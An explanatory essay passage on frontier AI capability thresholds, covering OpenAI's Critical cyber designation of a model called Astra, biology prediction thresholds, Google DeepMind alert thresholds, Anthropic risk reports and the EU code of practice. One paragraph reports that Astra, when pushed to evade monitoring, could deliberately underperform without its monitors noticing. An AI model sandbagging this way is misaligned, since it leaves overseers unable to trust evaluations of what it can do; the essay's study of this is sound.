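On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level. OpenAI released it two days later, with stronger safeguards and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

#### Which evidence carried the decision

OpenAI based its decision on all the evidence and did not publish how much weight it gave each part. But the expert-led work most closely matched the written threshold, because Astra attacked real, well-protected software with nobody guiding it. With only the benchmark scores, OpenAI would have had to argue that skill at exercises carried over to such targets.

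The benchmarks were still useful. Quick internal tests provided some of the evidence for the August warning, which gave OpenAI several weeks to improve its safeguards before the designation. The later benchmarks compared Astra with Sol on hundreds of tasks, which made it less likely that the browser and operating system had been lucky choices.

The evidence didn't fully meet the threshold, because the first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems and OpenAI described only two expert-led targets. In Irregular's outside tests, Astra found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target or solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI chose to be cautious, though one could have argued from the exact wording for another month of testing. AISI's Zero Energy result supported OpenAI's choice three months later.

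A fixed score would have been a poor substitute. If OpenAI had set the Critical threshold at 75% on ExploitBench, Sol would have crossed it too, despite solving only one of the 22 Sandbox Bench challenges. A rule based only on Sandbox Bench would have needed a cut-off between Sol's one success and Astra's ten, and OpenAI would have had little basis for choosing it in advance.

### Numerical thresholds in biology

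OpenAI uses numerical thresholds as warnings in some of its tests. To look for Critical ability in biology, it asks models to predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. For three new tests, it chose provisional thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. The threshold for the fourth test, on viral shells, also came from expert advice.

| What the model predicts | Warning threshold | Astra's best score |
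|---|---|---|
| How well altered viral shells package their contents | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which mammals' cell receptors let in certain bat coronaviruses | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra missed all four thresholds. OpenAI argues that predicting the effects of mutations in the human protein is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly at prediction may have limited Critical ability.

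The numbers make the result look more exact than it is, because the thresholds reflect what the experts and OpenAI judged to be worrying. OpenAI writes that the thresholds in the three new tests were difficult to set, and expects to change the methods and thresholds as it learns more. A later model's score of 0.61 on the protein test would be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show that the model could help an expert create a new pathogen.

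Low scores are also weaker evidence of low ability if the model may be hiding what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in tests where researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. This weakens the case for using low scores to rule out a biological capability, but it doesn't weaken the cyber designation, because a model can't produce a working exploit by underperforming. OpenAI's framework calls for elicitation that overcomes such underperformance, or a cautious estimate of how well the model could have done.

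### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) puts a warning stage before its main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels. The company runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds that a model should trigger before it reaches one of these levels. An alert can draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. When a model triggers an alert, the company examines how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and plans a response.

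A model reaches the cyber level, for example, if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A success rate could trigger the alert, but Google DeepMind would also have to consider what attackers could do without the model. It may also consider outside evaluations and incidents after release. Before releasing a model that reaches a Critical level, the company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

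To assess AI research capability, Google may rely partly on how much its models are speeding up its own work. It reasons that attackers may put more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than a safety team does, but that no one is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google itself. This is a good reason to use internal evidence for AI research, but it gives little support for using such evidence to judge weapons or hacking capabilities.

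Google DeepMind may respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold if it decides that the model is still far from the Critical level and the risk is acceptable. This can be sensible when a test is too easy, but an outsider who sees only the new threshold can't tell whether the company corrected a bad test or avoided an inconvenient result. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

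### What a weapons assessment must include

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and they have to cover more than test scores. Under version 3.4, each report must describe the threats, the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, and how well the safeguards work. Anthropic must then estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

As evidence on biology for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed automated evaluations, expert red-teaming (in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help) and two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and the other on a catastrophic scenario. The weapons sections of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered how people were using the models and whether anyone could find jailbreaks that defeated the safeguards.

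In August 2026 the company rated the risks from both known and new weapons as low. According to a news article on Webull, it was much less certain about new weapons, but did not conclude that its models could replace the scarce experts needed to develop them.

The same report disclosed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No capability test would have found this failure. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that there might be similar gaps elsewhere. When a company can no longer argue that its model is incapable of giving dangerous help, its case depends on safeguards like these, so it needs evidence that they are switched on and that they work.

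#### The EU's code of practice

The EU asks for a similar mixture of evidence in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

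Developers who sign that chapter agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations, which can include benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies. They must also collect evidence from sources other than model testing, such as research literature, past incidents and expert interviews. They then have to work out how the model could lead to harm, estimate how likely and severe that harm would be, and keep monitoring the model after release.

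The code also sets standards for the tests. Developers must show that their results are valid, reproducible and relevant to real conditions. Their elicitation must match what likely attackers could achieve and reduce the chance that a model deliberately underperforms. They usually also need independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator.

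Developers set their own risk levels under the code, but they must define these levels in terms of capabilities and make them measurable. They must also leave a safety margin and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The office can then question that reasoning, even though it hasn't set one pass rate for every company.

### When a test saturates

A test can saturate even if it has no maximum score for models to reach. One of Anthropic's research tests measures how much faster a model can make code run. According to hugobowne's digest, Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up, compared with 252-fold for Opus 4.5. The number can keep rising, but once models have passed the best human result, it can't be used as evidence that they are worse than people at the task.

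When models score near the maximum on a test, the test loses most of its value for ruling out a capability. But a high score doesn't prove that the capability is present, because a model may be excellent at short research tasks and still choose bad research projects.

The developer then has three main options. It can write a harder test, as OpenAI did for exploits, but a stronger model may soon saturate that one too. It can use different evidence, such as surveys and records of how fast its research is progressing. Or it can assume that the model has the capability and take the corresponding precautions, which is the safest option when they are practical.

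Anthropic has increasingly relied on evidence other than task-based tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's August risk report on an internal model that it had no plans to release. Anthropic was less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

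### Fixed scores or judgement

The best argument for fixed scores is that other people can check whether a company kept its commitments. It would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to make a "strong argument". When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its original policy, it found that one round of tests had finished three days late. In one domain, the tests hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer, and some evaluations had left out basic elicitation methods. The company could identify the first two failures precisely because its policy specified numbers.

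These failures also show a weakness of fixed rules. Anthropic said the three-day delay had improved its elicitation, so meeting the deadline might have produced a worse test. It also could not confidently estimate a sixfold buffer with the methods it had. A developer under pressure to satisfy such a rule may focus on producing the required number instead of looking for dangerous capabilities.

A developer that knows the test could also train a model to refuse or fail the particular tasks in it, leaving the underlying ability available to anyone who fine-tunes the model. Secret tests and outside testers reduce this problem, but then the public can't fully check the result.

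Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that poor benchmarks can give a false sense of security. They also criticise the common expert judgement that biological weapons are hard to make without practical knowledge that people can't easily learn from text. One of their counterexamples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The results of the eight-week laboratory trial suggest that practical skill is still a real obstacle for many novices. Even so, their criticism gives companies a reason to state such assumptions openly, because a mistaken one could affect every test they design and every score they interpret.

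Supporters of judgement can point to the Astra decision. OpenAI discounted a perfect score that it thought was contaminated, designed better tests, and treated attacks on real software as the most relevant evidence. A company that followed one fixed benchmark couldn't have corrected its decision in this way. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release as a result, which makes its decision more credible than a judgement that happens to allow an immediate launch.

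Detailed reports can make judgements easier to check. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much, including alarming information it could have kept private. Readers could not have learned about the missing biological filters from a pass rate. But the August report is 186 pages long, and few people have the time or expertise to check it.

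Critics still have good reason to worry about who makes the judgement. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another senior employee normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal group advises the company's leaders, who decide with oversight from a board committee. The people deciding have the best access to the evidence, but their company loses money and time if they decide a model is too dangerous.

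Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic revised its definition of the AI research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and its definition of the new-weapons threshold in May. It published each change, and its explanation of the July revision makes sense. But critics could reasonably be suspicious when a company redefines a danger just as its models approach it, and good reasons alone don't remove the conflict of interest.

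External review helps only if reviewers have enough information and are free to disagree. Anthropic requires full external review when a report covers a model that has crossed its AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. Otherwise, review is optional. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential details. A separate annual audit checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but doesn't assess its conclusions.

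A framework can keep some of the advantages of fixed scores by using them as triggers. If a model reaches a published score, the company has to investigate or add safeguards, whatever its staff think of the test. If the model scores lower, the company still has to consider the other evidence before ruling the capability out. Outsiders could check whether the company responded when required, even if they couldn't repeat its whole assessment. This protection would be much weaker if the company could raise the trigger after seeing a result, so someone outside the company should have to approve any such change.
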